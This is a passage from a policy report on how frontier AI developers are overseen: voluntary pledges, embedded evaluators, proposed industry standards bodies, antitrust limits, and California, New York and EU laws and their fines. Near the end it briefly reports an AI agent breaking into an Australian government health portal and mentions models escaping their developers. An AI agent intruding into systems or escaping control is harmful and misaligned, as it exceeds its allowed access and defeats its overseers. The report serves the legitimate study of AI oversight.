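In November, Canada, France, four other countries and ten companies supported a French-led declaration, the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The companies included Anthropic, OpenAI, France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere. Global News also lists Japan among the governments.

The companies promised to permit some independent testing, give early warning of serious incidents and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also plan a public collection of risk assessments in a standard format, which could be the most useful part. Companies now define their own thresholds and describe their own tests, so a reader can't easily tell whether one company's model is more dangerous than another's. A common format might help AI customers choose between companies, as peer review reports helped clients choose auditors.

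Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the declaration when BetaKit reported on it. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to anything in the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. INPO's reliance on the NRC partly supports his view.

### Embedded evaluators

In September, Amodei proposed a stronger form of outside checking, in which AI companies would give teams of independent evaluators "employee-like access" to verify whether the companies follow their safety practices and keep their commitments (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). Anthropic committed to this on its own, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match it, according to the news agency ANI.

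An evaluator who works inside the company can attend meetings, read internal messages and see how staff make decisions. Deloitte had no such access when it reviewed Arthur Andersen. A continuous presence also makes it harder for a company to prepare for an inspection, as KPMG did with stolen inspection lists. If a company is hiding something, an evaluator on the inside should be considerably more likely to detect it.

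It is less clear what happens after outside testers find a problem. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht that these testers "can't change companies' behavior" unless other measures support them. She wanted measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to people outside the company and a duty to fix the problems. Evaluators also need the company's invitation, and a company that controls their access and pay can make a critical team's work difficult, much as the large accounting firms did to the Public Oversight Board.

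Evaluators who spend years among a company's staff may gradually adopt the staff's view of which risks matter, and some may hope for a job there. Rotating the teams would reduce these dangers, but the evaluators would lose the inside knowledge that makes them useful.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, suggested that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. The reviewers would have the expertise, but this is essentially the peer review that the large accounting firms used until 2002, with the added difficulty that each company would have to show its most valuable product to a direct competitor. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a joint body to test models, partly inspired by FINRA.

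Amodei went further on 30 November, calling for a law that would require independent tests and embedded evaluators and let regulators block a company from training or releasing a model. Such a law would give the evaluators leverage they lack under a voluntary scheme.

### The six conditions applied

The comparison with an SRO fails because each developer judges only itself. FINRA's panels can expel a firm over its owners' objections, a sanction that a developer can hardly impose on itself. Even the Nasdaq dealers' committees included people from several firms, who could in principle have complained about one another. Developers' frameworks do avoid one danger of SROs, because a company can't directly punish its competitors with a framework that applies only to itself.

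Because a developer has complete access to its own records, the access that matters here is that of outsiders. In the inequality p × F ≥ g, embedded evaluators would raise p, the chance of detection. But F, the penalty, would still consist mainly of embarrassment, the loss of some customers and staff, and whatever the FTC could impose. The gain from a breach, g, might be several weeks' lead over a rival.

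Shared stake is the hardest condition to judge. A disaster caused by one company's model could lead to strict laws for all of them, much as nuclear operators feared after Three Mile Island. But unlike a utility with a local monopoly, an AI developer that pauses may lose customers to the companies that continue. So although all the companies would benefit from preventing disasters, each has a reason to leave the precautions to the others.

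| Condition | Developers' frameworks in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Coverage | Poor. Each framework binds only its author, and a company can decline to have one or change it. The accord has six signatories, and the Paris declaration lacks Google and Meta. |
| Independence | Weak. Employees run the tests and executives decide. Anthropic's trust and its limited outside reviews are partial exceptions. |
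| Access | By consent only. Embedded evaluators could see a great deal, but the company can withdraw its invitation. |
| Sanctions | Almost none beyond damage to reputation. The accord has no penalties. |
| Public backstop | Limited. No federal agency supervises compliance with the frameworks or the accord, though the FTC is investigating several companies. Some state and European laws now add legal duties. |
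| Shared stake | Mixed. One company's disaster could harm them all, but a company that pauses alone may lose business to its rivals. |

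## Plans for an industry standards body for frontier AI

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI developers, in 2023. It publishes guidance on testing models and coordinates how its members manage risk. By April 2026 every major frontier developer except xAI belonged to it, according to Thomas (2026) in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

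The Forum covers much more of its industry than the Investment Bankers Conference of 1936 did, but it shares the Conference's main weakness. No law requires a developer to join, no public agency supervises the Forum, and members can ignore its guidance because it has no legal force. Thomas, who was a law student at Harvard when he wrote the article, calls the Forum a "proto-SRO" and wants Congress to turn it into a real one.

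He blames competition for the erosion of voluntary commitments. He argues that a careful developer can lose investors as well as customers, but not if every developer has to run the same tests.

### The proposals of 2026

Thomas (2026) recounts in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a plan for federal regulation of frontier AI in June. Google's white paper adopted FINRA's structure and called the new body a "FARO". Developers had a practical reason to want formal rules. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it, and the White House then put similar pressure on OpenAI. Officials lifted both restrictions after informal negotiations.

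On 14 July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own plan for an industry-funded standards body under federal supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Participation would be voluntary at first, but once the process had been shown to work, developers would have to go through it to release a model in the United States.

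Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. It would create an independent regulator for frontier AI, modelled on FINRA and reporting to the SEC. The SEC has far more experience than any other agency in supervising SROs, but it was losing staff, and Thomas points out that it lacks the technical experts and security clearances needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

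None of these plans explained what would happen when a developer broke a rule or disputed a test result. Thomas tried to address this in a second article, published on 30 July, which contains the most detailed design so far.

### Thomas's supervised body

Under this design, Congress would require every company with a model trained on at least 10²⁶ floating point operations to join. A floating point operation is a single piece of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers, so the threshold measures how much calculation went into training. Only a handful of models on the market exceeded it in July. The threshold is easy to check but is a crude measure of danger, because a company might train a dangerous model with less calculation. The supervisor, rather than the members, would therefore update the threshold and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do. The supervisor could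 also designate companies that had structured themselves to avoid the threshold.

Thomas changed his mind about several features between April and July:

| Feature | April | July |
|---|---|---|
| Industry seats on the board | One for each member company | Elected by the members, after a possible transition |
| Money | Fees from AI developers | A levy on companies that sell computing power |
| Supervisor | A new agency | An agency built from part of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation |

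Most of the changes are improvements. Elected governors make it harder for one company to push through a rule that mainly hurts a rival. A levy on computing power would spread the cost across the whole industry, so no developer could threaten to withhold a large part of the budget. This benefit is limited because Google and Microsoft both sell computing power and develop AI models.

The levy would have to raise a lot of money. Thomas assumes that a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year. If companies spent $200 billion a year on computing power (an invented figure), a levy of 0.1% would raise $200 million, enough to pay for 200 such engineers and nothing else. He wants the statute to set a minimum percentage, to keep members from underfunding the body, and a maximum, to limit its growth.

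The board would have two or three more independent governors than industry ones. It would approve rules and settle disputes, while technical staff drafted the rules and separate enforcement staff audited the developers. The audits would cover how a company chose its data, trained its model and monitored it after release. Even a model meant only for the developer's own employees would have to pass safety tests before they used it. This matters because several of the incidents of 2026 happened before release.

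Thomas's April article gives the example of a model that scores above the limit on a test of whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer must then run a specified set of further tests and submit the results. If they are poor, it has to add safeguards or hold the model back. A developer that disputes a finding would first try to settle with the staff. If that failed, a formal decision would follow, which the developer could appeal to the board, the supervisor and a federal court. In the April version, the industry body could suspend a model that a company released without completing the process. By July, Thomas expected the body to handle lighter penalties, such as extra tests, and to leave suspensions and large fines mostly to the supervisor.

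He also wants the body to license the safety officers who approve a company's tests. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation relied on compliance officers whose careers depended on the companies they were checking. An officer could lose the licence for approving a bad test, and could take it to another employer after refusing to approve one. The officers would also have a joint committee with direct access to the board. With only about a dozen potential employers, though, an officer with a reputation for being difficult might still struggle to find another job.

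An industry body has little reason to keep improving its rules if nobody presses it to. Thomas expects it to write one set that satisfies the statute and then stop. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a given subject by a deadline and write one itself if the response was inadequate. The same threat made the SRO stricter in DeMarzo and colleagues' model.

### How the federal plan stalled

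The Information, a technology news site, reported that a draft executive order that would have created a body with federal oversight failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Stan (2026) repeats this report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* and adds that her outlet had not verified it.

It is unclear which officials opposed the order, or why. The president's statements suggest he would not have fought hard for it. He has called fears about AI "a hoax" and said the industry could "self police", according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026).

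The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the natural supervisor for such a body, was also in a weak position. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department and tests frontier models for the government, and both OpenAI and Thomas wanted to build on its expertise. Its director resigned in July after three months, leaving it without a permanent head, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026).

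A signed order would still have created a weaker body than FINRA. Thomas argues that only Congress can make membership compulsory and give the body's rules legal force. He suggests the president could start with a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which can exempt companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate at the government's request. The government could then buy AI only from developers that met the body's standards. This would reward companies for joining, much as trade discounts once rewarded dealers for joining the NASD.

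### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been discussing a standards body before Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with the other two companies, The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

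Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. According to Stan, later reports said that its standards would cover pre-release testing, safety incident reporting and the certification of independent auditors. The working group had considered several well-known people for chief executive.

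As of early December 2026, the Authority is best treated as a plan. A claim that it formally launched in early October seems to come only from a news aggregator, not from the companies. The table compares what is publicly known about it with two of the plans for a supervised body.

| | Thomas, July 2026 | Hassabis, July 2026 | Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory above a threshold | Voluntary, later a condition of release in the United States | Three founders, no legal duty to join |
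| Board | Independent majority | Would include leading scientists | Not announced |
| Money | Levy on computing power | Industry | Not announced |
| Supervisor | An agency built from CAISI | Federal supervision | None |
| Tests | Before release or internal use, with audits throughout | Up to 30 days before release | Standards for tests, with certified auditors |
| Penalties | Extra tests, fines and suspensions | No release once the process is compulsory, otherwise undefined | Not set out |

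The Treasury-backed plan would have given the SEC the supervisor's role, but most of its other features never became public.

One of the prospective founders already says that a voluntary body will not be enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wanted the law he proposed on 30 November to include outside checks, risk assessments and limits on the speed of AI development. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" (quoted in thezvi, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

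### How the Authority meets the six conditions

The Authority's coverage would be poor at first. Its three founders are among the most important developers, but xAI and Meta also build frontier models, and any founder could leave. Other developers might join if membership became valuable, for example because insurers or large customers required it. Without such pressure, a company that finds the standards too expensive can stay out.

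The Authority would be more independent if it had long-term funding that its founders could not withdraw and a board on which they lacked a majority. A famous chief executive would not make it independent. The Public Oversight Board had eminent members, but the audit profession still refused to pay for the reviews the board wanted.

Access would depend on the companies' cooperation. The Council on Foreign Relations article notes that outside testers now see models at each company's discretion, under a confidentiality agreement, one release at a time. thezvi writes that even the evaluators Anthropic and OpenAI have let inside get less access than employees, partly to protect trade secrets. The Authority could help by requiring every member to accept the same terms, to stop companies from bargaining separately with each auditor.

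The Authority's strongest penalty would probably be expulsion, but this would also hurt the Authority. If three founders funded it equally, expelling one would cost it a third of its income. Publishing a member's failures or withdrawing its certificate would cost the Authority less, but would work only if customers or governments took notice.

No government agency would supervise the Authority. City Journal, which defends self-regulation as a way for companies to keep their freedom to compete, quotes the law professor Aram Gavoor's view that companies govern themselves partly "to stave off federal or state intervention". The threat of legislation can therefore partly substitute for a supervisor. That threat is weaker when the president says that the industry can police itself, and there is no existing agency for the industry to fear.

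The founders' shared interest is as mixed as that of frontier developers in general. Thomas argues that members would want the body to scrutinise their rivals, because any given rule burdens some companies more than others. This could help enforcement, but Nasdaq's dealers also watched their rivals closely to keep prices up.

Certifying auditors may be the Authority's most useful job. The White House Accord sets no common method for its outside audits, and a shared standard would make it harder for a company to hire an unqualified auditor. Auditors would still have a reason to please the company that pays them.

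### Capture

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He notes that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei, its chief executive, called for a slower pace. A leading company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still benefit from keeping its lead.

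The Council on Foreign Relations article compares an industry-funded tester to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks that created mortgage bonds paid agencies to rate them. An agency that gave low ratings could lose business to a more generous competitor, and many bonds with top ratings turned out to be very risky. A single compulsory testing body would avoid some of this danger because developers could not choose a more lenient tester, as they could if a standards body certified several competing auditors.

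Under the article's proposal, AI companies would not fund anyone who defines "safe" or "tested". They would pay only for shared testing equipment and software, and the people who evaluated the models would be separate from both groups. This would protect the standards better than a board with an independent majority would. The proposal doesn't specify who would provide the neutral funding, and if Congress did, it could cut the budget as easily as an industry could. Separating the jobs may also be hard. Thomas, criticising another proposal, argues that a group that sets requirements for auditors has to run its own tests to know whether the auditors' results are valid.

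To guard against capture, Thomas proposes a board with an independent majority. A committee, also mostly independent, would nominate new independent governors, and each nominee would need the support of most industry governors as well as most sitting independent ones. Thomas hopes this will produce governors whom the companies respect, but it would also let the companies block anyone they fear. On a board of eight independent and five industry governors, three of the industry governors could reject every strict candidate. The supervisor could veto weak candidates but would have no power to appoint a better one itself.

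Thomas answers that every kind of regulator can be captured, and that AI companies already lobby officials in private. An SRO would at least move some of that influence into a public process. This is a fair defence of a supervised SRO that has to publish its proposals and take comments, but a much weaker one of a voluntary body, which can decide in private.

He also concedes that Congress could give a public agency the advantages of an SRO, including industry funding and high salaries, but he thinks it never would. The PCAOB, a legally private body whose board the SEC appoints, suggests a middle course. A similar body for AI could hire experts outside the civil service without giving developers board seats.

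### Smaller and open-weight developers

Established developers could use safety rules to keep out competitors. A $20 million test is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on a model, but it might ruin a start-up. Thomas replies that anyone training a frontier model already needs billions of dollars, so compliance adds little to the cost of entry.

That is convincing while the rules apply only to the largest models. But training becomes cheaper over time, so a fixed threshold would gradually cover smaller companies too. Members that benefited would have little reason to ask for a change. Thomas's decision to let the supervisor set the threshold is therefore one of the best parts of his design. In a voluntary body, the founders would presumably set it.

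Open-weight models are a harder problem for a standards body. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model or retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the body cannot recall the copies. The body may also have a commercial reason to treat these models harshly, because they compete with the products that OpenAI and Anthropic sell.

Thomas would have the supervisor write the rules for these models. It would keep a register of models that had passed publicly funded tests, and American companies could offer only registered models. Each company would have to declare, under threat of a penalty, that it had not retrained the model to be more dangerous. Public funding would spare small companies the cost of testing, and the supervisor does not sell a competing product. The rules would still not cover someone who downloads the weights and runs the model privately.

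### Antitrust law and the constitution

Competitors who agree to test their models can easily also agree on when to sell them. If three developers promise one another not to sell a model until 30 days after testing begins, customers wait longer and no company risks losing business by waiting. The promise might also prevent a disaster. A court would have to decide whether the safety benefit justified the loss of competition, and the companies could not be sure in advance how it would rule.

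Amodei asked for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that sought such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

A common testing method is much easier to defend than an agreement to delay releases, and developers could adopt such a method without sharing their prices or launch dates. An antitrust exemption could cover only named safety tests and require a government official to attend the meetings. The NASD's committees show why an outsider should be present, since their members discussed the odd-eighths convention and agreed not to interfere with it.

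A statute could settle the antitrust problem but would raise the constitutional one. The private nondelegation doctrine limits what a private body can do with government power, so it would pose little risk to a purely voluntary Authority. If Congress made membership compulsory and gave the Authority's rules legal force, a developer could sue as Alpine Securities and the horse owners did.

Thomas's design accounts for most of this. The supervisor would approve every rule and hear appeals, and could amend rules or enforce them itself. These powers resemble the SEC's over FINRA and go well beyond those the horseracing law originally gave the FTC. Leaving suspensions to the supervisor also helps. If the industry body could order them, a developer might have to withdraw its main product and lose its customers before any public official had reviewed the decision, which is the kind of harm that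 worried the appeals court in *Alpine*.

Thomas's plan has a tension that careful drafting may not remove. Thomas notes, in discussing *Trump v. Slaughter*, that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so the plan relies on a private board to insulate AI regulation from politics. Only the board could remove its members, who would serve staggered terms of more than four years. But the doctrine tolerates private regulators because a public agency controls them. Giving the board more freedom would protect it better against a partisan president, but would also make it easier to argue that the board wields government power without accountability. A court might even decide that such a body is part of the government, and then its members' protection against removal could be unlawful.

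Close supervision is the safer choice legally, but it brings back the political influence that Thomas wants to avoid. He would require the supervisor to give reasons for its edits, limit them to subjects listed in the statute, and let the courts settle disputes. These limits would help against an agency that wanted to rewrite a rule for political purposes, but less against one that quietly refused to approve anything.

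### Foreign models

American rules would put American developers at a disadvantage if customers could switch to an untested foreign model. Google's white paper and Hassabis therefore propose that the rules cover foreign models. Thomas would bar American cloud companies and resellers from offering a foreign model unless the body had certified it. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no vote and no seats on the board, partly because their employees could not get clearance for secret tests.

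The rule would be fairly easy to enforce against companies but very hard against individuals. Thomas says companies account for most AI use and much of the risk. He is probably right about use, but the claim about risk is more doubtful, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to buy access through a corporate cloud account.

Google's white paper suggests that, in the long run, each country should test its own developers' models and accept the others' results. This would avoid duplicate tests and let developers keep their secrets in their own country. But governments would have to trust one another's testers, and the Council on Foreign Relations article predicts that officials in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo will be reluctant to accept a body funded by American industry.

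An industry standards body for frontier AI would also attract spies, because it would see unreleased models from every major developer. A finding that a model could attack a power grid would be a military secret, and FINRA has never had to protect information of this kind. The body would need staff with security clearances to run some of the most important tests, but it might lose the public's trust if intelligence agencies took charge of its secrets.

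### How AI differs from broking

FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while an AI body might have a dozen. A small membership makes supervision easier, since officials can follow each developer closely and misconduct is harder to conceal. It also makes each member more powerful. FINRA can expel a small brokerage without disturbing the market, but suspending a leading AI model could interrupt thousands of businesses, and perhaps government departments, that depend on it. The SEC had a similar problem with the New York Stock Exchange when the main penalty available was to close the exchange.

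Tests for AI also go out of date much faster than rules about selling bonds. Thomas would copy the SEC's quick procedure for minor changes, under which a new rule takes effect at once and the agency has 60 days to reverse it. The body could then replace an obsolete test in days. Larger changes would need prior approval, which the agency would decide on within months. The choice of procedure would matter because lowering a pass mark by a few points can look like a minor technical change and still let a dangerous model through.

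Even when a model passes a test, the result can be uncertain. Suppose a developer needs extra safeguards if its model can complete at least half of all hacking tasks of a certain kind. Testers give the model 100 of these tasks and it completes 45. Even if the tasks are a fair sample, the model's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 55%. If it completes the same share of 1,000 tasks, the range narrows to about 42% to 48%, and the testers can be fairly confident that the model is below the limit. A developer in a hurry has a reason to prefer the smaller test. The result is also weak evidence of what the model can do once the company gives it new tools, so a single certificate on the day of release is not enough.

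Penalties after the event work worst of all. A broker who cheats a customer can usually repay the money, but a company that causes a catastrophe may not have enough to cover the damage. Suppose a company worth $500 billion could spend $1 billion to remove a one-in-1,000 risk of a disaster that would cost $5 trillion. The expected harm to society is $5 billion, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the company can lose at most $500 billion, so its own expected loss is $500 million, and if it cares only about money, it will not spend $1 billion to avoid that.

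In the inequality p × F ≥ g, the penalty F cannot exceed what the company owns, however large a fine the law allows. Insurance does not cover the rest. Thomas notes that the whole pool of private nuclear insurers offers only $500 million of cover, less than the insurance on a single airliner. This is the best argument for requiring developers to pass tests before release, backed by someone who can stop the release.

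Other designs try to give companies the right incentives without a single industry body. Two of those that Thomas discusses are worth comparing with his own:

- In "regulatory markets", a government-organised group of experts sets the required results and licenses private auditors. A developer cannot release a model without an auditor's approval. Developers would have less influence over the rules than in an SRO, though they might look for the most lenient auditor.
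- In "private governance", the government certifies several competing bodies, and a developer that joins one gets protection from some lawsuits. If one member's failure leads the government to withdraw the body's certificate, every member loses that protection.

Private governance would create a shared stake by law, as the Price-Anderson Act did for nuclear operators. Members could lose a legal protection because of one careless member, so they would have a reason to keep it out or make it improve. Thomas objects that this pressure would be weak in a body with few members. Competing bodies might also attract developers by offering easier rules, as happened when British firms could choose between SROs. Victims of a disaster can recover little by suing a developer it has bankrupted, so a reckless company may value protection from lawsuits less than the scheme assumes.

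## Laws that enforce developers' frameworks

A legislature can require an AI company to write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them. Officials then don't have to decide which tests each model needs, a decision they might get wrong or take years to make. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, works this way.

Suppose a developer's framework says that a team will spend two weeks trying to break a model's filters before each release, but the company releases a model after three days of testing. If the framework were voluntary, the company would risk little more than embarrassment. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can ask a court to fine the company. The attorney general has to prove only that the company did not follow its framework, which is much easier than proving that the model was dangerous.

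SB 53 resembles Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that no agency approves the rules. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, including danger thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights, but nobody can reject a framework for being too lenient. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. This means a developer that expects to miss a promise can rewrite it first, and one that promises little is unlikely to be penalized for breaking its framework.

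A company can also write a document to comply with the law and keep a separate one for other audiences. thezvi points out that Anthropic produced a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in addition to its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a court treats only the compliance framework as the legal framework, any stricter promises in the Responsible Scaling Policy remain voluntary.

### California, New York, Illinois and the European Union

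New York's RAISE Act closely follows SB 53, especially since its 2026 amendments. The European Union's AI Act imposes broader duties and much larger fines.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those earning over $500 million a year | Much the same | Developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
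| Main duties | Publish a framework and a report on each new model, and report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Publish a framework and reports on new models, and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents |
| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission, through its AI Office |
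| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits, which could make it much harder for developers to hide violations of their frameworks. How much the audits help will depend on whether auditors examine individual test records, as the PCAOB's inspectors examine audit files, or check only management systems, as Responsible Care's certifiers did.

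The EU's AI Act states developers' duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in 2025 after consulting developers and others. A developer that signs the code writes a safety and security framework, decides what level of risk it will accept, and sends the framework and a report on each model to the AI Office. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. A developer that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

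The Commission can also demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives a state official comparable power over a model. Of the laws in the table, the EU's is the closest to Braithwaite's scheme, because an official who thinks a framework is too weak can act on that judgment.

Even so, the duty to report incidents may have a large gap. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that the duty's scope depends heavily on how the Act defines a serious incident. The Act defines one by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. If an AI agent breaks into a computer system and leaves without causing such harm, the developer can argue that it has nothing to report. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an incident in May 2026 involving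 RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. Regulators need to hear about near misses like these, since they may be the only warning before a more serious incident.

### How much the fines deter

These fines deter a breach if p × F, the chance of detection times the penalty, is at least as large as the gain, g. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a single source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. At that rate the company takes in $1 million about every eight minutes.

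A hypothetical developer with the same revenue is considering skipping some of the tests it promised. The example treats extra revenue as profit, uses the maximum fine for one violation, and leaves out any loss of customers or staff.

- Releasing a model a week early adds 2% to one week's revenue, so g is about $25 million.
- Releasing it a month early adds 10% to one month's revenue, so g is about $540 million.

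| | SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Largest fine (F) | $1 million | $1.95 billion |
| Chance of detection needed to deter a $25 million gain | Impossible, even at 100% | 1.3% |
| Chance of detection needed to deter a $540 million gain | Impossible, even at 100% | 28% |

California's fine would not deter either breach, even if the state caught every offender. A court could increase the fine by counting several violations, but it would have to count 25 to match even the smaller gain. New York's higher maximum for repeat offenders makes little difference at this scale.

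The European result is more encouraging but probably too favourable. The Commission does not have to impose the maximum fine, and a fine paid years later costs the company less in present value. The Act also bases the fine on the previous year's turnover, which may be much lower than the current rate for a fast-growing company. If that turnover were a third of the current rate, the largest fine would be $650 million, and the Commission would need an 83% chance of detecting the second breach.

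SB 53 can still influence companies that care about more than the fine. A lawsuit by the attorney general would frighten some business customers, and the law protects employees who report serious dangers. Journalists and researchers can also check the published reports.

### Broken promises as deception

The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices in almost any industry, without a special law on AI. It has to show that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers and that it mattered to their decisions. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

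The case is fairly simple if a developer advertises that outside experts test every model before release and then releases one without those tests. A case over a framework's technical details would be harder, because the company could argue that customers had never read them and chose its chatbot for other reasons. Careful wording is also a defence, since a promise like Anthropic's to make "a significant effort" to match a rival's better safeguards is difficult to prove false.

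The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first act of deception of this kind. It usually obtains an order for the company to stop, and can seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook paid no fine in 2012 when it settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy. In 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order. A developer under such an order would have a stronger reason to keep its promises than a developer that had never been caught.

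An FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters. The agency's power to demand documents and testimony may prove the most useful part of the investigation, because officials could compare what the companies published with what their staff wrote internally. Such investigations can take years and may end in a settlement or no action.

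### California's verifiers and auditors

State prosecutors and the FTC employ few people who can judge whether a company tested an AI model properly. California plans to rely on private specialists. Random Lengths News, a Californian newspaper, describes two recently signed laws that Governor Gavin Newsom has told state agencies to fast-track. SB 813 creates a framework for independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess AI models for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

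An early version of SB 813 would have encouraged developers to volunteer for certification by giving those who obtained a certificate a defence against some lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and one of the experts advising Newsom, has long argued for a market in private regulators. Under her proposal, the government would license these regulators and set the results they must achieve. Each company would have to buy the services of one, but could choose which.

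A licence or a register controls who may work as a verifier, but the developer normally still chooses and pays the verifier. Client-paid auditing created the same conflict of interest at Enron. Suppose a verifier earns $5 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. Reporting a serious failure in the first year would put the other $20 million at risk. The state could revoke the verifier's licence for a dishonest report, but only if somebody discovered that the report was wrong.

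A draft federal bill from Anthropic addresses part of this problem. The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* explains that developers could pay evaluators listed on a government register as long as the payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out a bonus for a favorable report, but evaluators would still have a reason to please the developer because they would want next year's contract.

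A register of qualified auditors could support a stronger remedy, in which the state assigns auditors to developers and pays the auditors from a levy, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. But there are only a handful of AI developers and not many people qualified to examine them, so a state might struggle to find enough auditors without ties to any of the companies.

### Moves towards direct public control

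On 18 November 2026 Newsom published recommendations that would go well beyond SB 53. The state, rather than each company, would set the basic safety standards. Developers would need independent testing while they trained, released and ran their models, and would have to prepare verified ways to shut them down. In an emergency, the state could order a shutdown.

The proposals would also let California cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model helps design its own successor with little or no human involvement. Varona (2026) describes the document as proposals for legislation to close a gap in federal oversight, so none of it is binding yet.

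Australia announced similar plans on 10 November, after an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists six proposed duties. Frontier developers would have to:

- keep up security controls throughout development and use
- identify and manage serious risks
- allow independent evaluation
- report incidents to the government rapidly
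- maintain and publish a safety framework
- adapt to new standards as the technology changes.

Developers would still write their own frameworks, but a new regulator would enforce the duties with "significant penalties", and the Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. The government has not decided which companies to cover, how large the penalties will be or when the rules will start. According to Piper Alderman, the government has accepted a recommendation to explore limits on how officials can use information that companies disclose about incidents. Companies may report more if they don't expect the report to be used against them, which is similar to INPO's argument for secrecy. But if the protection is too broad, a careless developer could escape punishment by reporting an incident first.

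### Congress

*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) describes federal legislation as largely stalled, but Democrats take control of both houses in January and several bills are waiting. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would let the government stop companies from deploying dangerous models. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework, published on 7 October, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory, write safety standards. Independent auditors would check that developers met the standards before releasing covered models, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

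Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked in October, would do less to restrain developers. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) sets out the main terms. Developers would have to test models, publish safety plans and report incidents. Outside evaluators would review them regularly and tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger. The government could block a model only if it could foresee a near-term disaster that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer, and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also override, or pre-empt, some state laws.

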